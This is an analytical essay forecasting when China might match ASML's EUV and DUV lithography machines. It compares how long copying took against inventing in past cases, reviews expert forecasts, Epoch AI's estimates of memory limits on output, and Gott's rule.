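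Chinese engineers can learn from foreign hardware too. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The Shenzhen prototype contains parts from old ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and earn bonuses for putting them back together. This work helps with research, but salvaged parts cannot keep a factory running for years.

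Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML. The latest round of China's national chip fund is worth $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets. Chinese suppliers can also be more confident of finding buyers than ASML's suppliers were, because the state wants EUV machines and AI chips could create demand for more than 100 a year. A Tsinghua University group is trying a different way of producing EUV light, using a particle accelerator. Low and colleagues are very sceptical that this will get China a commercial machine sooner, because producing the light is only a small part of building one.

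AI could also help rivals catch up. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI systems can already help write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Low and colleagues call the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty, because engineers still have to test materials and run real wafers.

Physical work limits how much AI could shorten the remaining 12 to 14 years of EUV work. If half of that time goes to running machines and wafers, which AI cannot speed up, six or seven years would remain even if AI did the other half instantly. The date would then move from 2037–39 to 2031–32. If AI could remove only a fifth of the work, the date would be 2035 or 2036. The true share of physical work is unknown, and stronger AI might also shorten that part by choosing better experiments.

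The main reasons to expect a later date concern factories. Toolmakers improve a machine by watching it fail in a working fab, but Chinese fabs have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre DUV machine in 2011 but has made no commercial sales of it. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls have made SMIC and other Chinese fabs less reluctant to use domestic machines by leaving them with fewer alternatives.

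SMIC is also a smaller and less experienced partner than TSMC was for ASML. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC's was $8 billion in 2024. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML that the director in charge of EUV called them "one team". SMIC's yields at its most advanced nodes are poor, so when a wafer fails, SMIC's engineers may not be able to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused the failure.

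China's parts suppliers are behind too. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and the German company Trumpf for lasers, both world leaders before EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines need, and have barely begun work on coatings for EUV. Even with its own EUV machine, China would still be open to an embargo if the machine needed Japanese coatings.

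### Does a copier need as long as the inventor?

The AI Futures method assumes that China will take as long as ASML or the wider industry did. The evidence from past cases is mixed. The Soviet crash programme took four years to build an atomic bomb, even with a stolen design, while the Manhattan Project took three and a half.

Samsung, by contrast, had a working 64K memory chip nine months after its founder decided to enter the business, because it could license the design from Micron and buy the tools. Japanese firms had spent years developing theirs. China can't license ASML's EUV designs or buy the parts, so Samsung's nine months are a poor guide to how long China will need to match EUV.

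Mansfield's study of commercial products found that copying took 70 percent as long as inventing on average. The Soviet Union took about 2.1 times as long as the United States to get from the decision to build a hydrogen bomb to a two-stage test. Applying each ratio to the remaining years in the AI Futures forecast, counted from China's 2025 prototypes, gives these dates:

| Time needed, relative to the inventor | Example | DUV for 7 nm | EUV for 5 nm |
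|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fast copies in Mansfield's sample | 2028–29 | 2030–31 |
| 0.7 | Mansfield's average | 2031–33 | 2033–35 |
| 1 | Low and colleagues' assumption | 2033–36 | 2037–39 |
| 1.15 | Soviet atomic bomb | 2034–38 | 2039–41 |
| 2.1 | Soviet hydrogen bomb | 2042–48 | 2050–54 |

By Low and colleagues' dates, China has so far advanced in DUV about as fast as the original developers, though it has had more foreign machines to study than ASML ever had. China took 23 years from SMEE's founding to reach the DUV stage that the world industry had reached in 19. Counted from SMEE's first KrF machine, it took 14 years, compared with ASML's 16.

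How China's speed in developing EUV compares with ASML's depends on when China's effort began. If it began in 2015, China took ten years to reach a stage that ASML reached nine to eleven years after the industry's first consortium formed. If it began in 2021, China took four years, or about 0.4 times as long. The effort is probably better described as a crash programme that started in 2021, but its pace may not last. Salvaged parts and former ASML staff help most with getting a first machine to produce light. China still has to make the machine run reliably in a factory, which Nikon failed to do.

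TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the masks and the vacuum system each took around ten years to be nearly ready for volume production. A rival with enough money could work on all four at once. If it started in 2021, the separate parts would be nearly ready around 2031, and it would still have to make them work together.

The hydrogen bomb is the least useful comparison in the table, because the Soviets were missing an idea, while the ideas behind EUV are public. A ratio of 0.4 would require the factory stage to go as fast as the prototype did, and nothing in ASML's history suggests it will. Ratios of 0.7 to 1.15 seem the most defensible, and they put Chinese 5-nanometre EUV production between 2033 and 2041.

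### What other forecasters count as success

The remaining forecasts range from 2028 to the 2040s, and much of the spread comes from different definitions of success.

In July 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China a decade behind in chip technology (Fortune, 2024). Later that year he put the gap at 10 to 15 years, as Shilov reports in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, and he repeated that estimate in November 2026. If he means that China's technology matches the frontier of 10 to 15 years ago, then China has advanced as fast as the frontier for two years. If he means that China needs 10 to 15 years to catch up, his expected date has slipped from 2034–39 to 2036–41, much as forecasts of the Soviet bomb did.

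According to 凤凰网, Fouquet thinks the difficulty is less in building an EUV machine than in getting its optics, light source, precise control and long-term stability right. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, so a rival that made its first ten in 2037 would still be far from matching ASML's output.

Frank Rohmund, head of the chip division at Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, gave a similar figure in September 2026. He called 15 years "a reasonable estimate" for China to develop an EUV machine, according to the Korean news report *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과* (권, 2026). He added that it was hard to judge how fast China was moving. Both men know the technology well, but their companies benefit when investors believe the monopoly is safe. ASML's shares fell 8 percent on the news of China's DUV production.

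Analysts at the bank UBS judged Chinese patents for light sources and lasers to be about as mature as ASML's were in 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that they expect China to have no viable alternative to EUV within a decade, but to manufacture immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years. TNW concludes that Dutch export licences for DUV machines, Europe's strongest lever over Chinese chipmaking, may lose their effect long before the EUV ban does.

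UBS's DUV forecast of 2028 to 2031 and Low and colleagues' forecast of 2032 to 2038 can both be right because they cover different milestones. UBS forecasts when China will make many machines, while Low and colleagues forecast when fabs will use such machines to make 7-nanometre chips in volume. ASML needed six years to go from its 2009 machine to one that could print 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC needed another three years to sell such chips. Adding those six to nine years to UBS's dates gives 2034 to 2040.

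Patents show what engineers have invented, but not how long a machine's light source runs before it breaks down. The patents UBS examined also covered only the light source, not the mirrors.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about China. In March 2026 he predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so the term can describe almost anything from a laboratory demonstration to a machine ready for a factory. At ASML's pace, China would start 5-nanometre production in 2040 if its 2030 machines matched ASML's 2010 prototype, or in 2031 if they matched its 2019 machine. Patel's forecast therefore does little to narrow down when the chokepoint will end.

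The EUV researcher Ahn Jin-ho told The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a one-off demonstration is possible but a system for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely "within the next decade". The headline shortens this to "this decade", which ends six years sooner. The start-up Langdao Silex promises to commercialise its EUV light source, a single component of such a system, in three to five years, according to Jo.

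| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What counts as success | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–31 |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | A commercial EUV light source | 2029–31 |
| Dylan Patel | March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | 7-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese DUV machines | 2032–38 |
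| UBS | September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | after 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | April 2026 | EUV machines fit for high-volume manufacturing | after 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | 5-nanometre chips in volume on Chinese EUV machines | 2037–44 |
| Frank Rohmund | September 2026 | A Chinese EUV machine | about 2041 |

The forecasts that define success as volume production with EUV all put it after 2036. They are not independent, because every forecaster knows ASML's history and several probably know one another's figures.

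Surveys and forecasting platforms have had trouble with definitions too. The 2021 CSET survey asked when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is a vaguer and harder goal than a working machine. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, one question is when China will make a "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might satisfy that wording years before any factory could use the machine. Low and colleagues find that forecasts from the think tank RAND are also sensitive to wording, and that neither RAND nor Metaculus gives detailed reasoning for its forecasts.

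### Memory and total output to 2030

Lithography limits how good each Chinese chip can be, but in 2026 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI forecasts both limits up to 2030. Its figures start from the Chinese memory maker CXMT's plans to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from about 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

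Nvidia's lead in output is then the product of its lead in memory and its lead in the computing power that each gigabyte of memory supports:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power made | about 200× | about 100× |

On these figures, the memory chokepoint would loosen considerably by 2028, but Huawei would still make only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Lithography restrictions would become the main limit, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than the ones SMIC can make. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's share would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 percent.

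Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which Chinese firms process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make chips with the computing power of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is still less than the 23 million Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia in 2026, so Huawei would be more than four years behind in output. The scenario requires China's HBM wafer production to grow more than fivefold between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, about twice the growth Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT.

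Epoch AI's forecast depends partly on the lithography forecasts. It assumes that Chinese lithography machines for denser chips will not arrive until after 2030, which would limit SMIC to the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until then. Huawei's first AI chip with stacked circuits is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship one in 2028.

China needs every layer at once, so it stays blocked until the last chokepoint gives way. Suppose lithography, memory and manufacturing each had a 50 percent chance of giving way by 2035. If the three were independent, the chance that all had given way by then would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13 percent. If they all gave way together or not at all, it would be 50 percent. Reality is probably between these two cases, because the same state money and shortage of experienced engineers affect all three.

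### A forecast from age alone

There is also a way to forecast the end of a monopoly without choosing a reference class. The American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in 1993. It assumes only that the present is a random moment in the monopoly's life. The share of that life already past is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. For a monopoly that has lasted T years to go on for more than r more years, the share already past must be below T/(T + r), so:

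probability of lasting r more years = T / (T + r)

Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. Under his rule, the wall had a 25 percent chance, or 8/(8 + 24), of standing for more than 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

ASML's EUV monopoly has lasted seven years, counting from the first commercial chips in 2019. The rule gives it a 50 percent chance of lasting seven more, so the median end date is 2033. Its chance of lasting until 2030 is 64 percent. Low and colleagues' range for EUV runs from 2037 to 2044, and the monopoly has a 39 percent chance of lasting until the start of that range and a 28 percent chance of lasting until the end.

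Here too, the median depends heavily on the start date. Counting from 2017, when ASML shipped its first machine suited to high-volume production, moves it to 2035.

The rule can be more accurate than experts. In July 1948 the American atomic monopoly was three years old, so the rule gave a median of three more years, ending in July 1951. That was two years closer to the first Soviet test than the forecast the CIA made that month. But the Franck committee's 1945 forecast was much closer than either.

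Gott's rule is a baseline forecast that uses no knowledge of lithography. It would give the same answer whether China had no EUV programme or already had a machine printing chips in a test factory. Its median also moves two years later for every year the monopoly survives. The median end date calculated in 2023 was 2027, and it would be 2041 if the monopoly were still intact in 2030.

The rule's one assumption, that people ask when a monopoly will end at a random moment, is also doubtful, because they ask after noticing a rival working to end it. The rule also does not predict which rival will succeed. The American start-up Substrate could break ASML's monopoly without China getting any machines.
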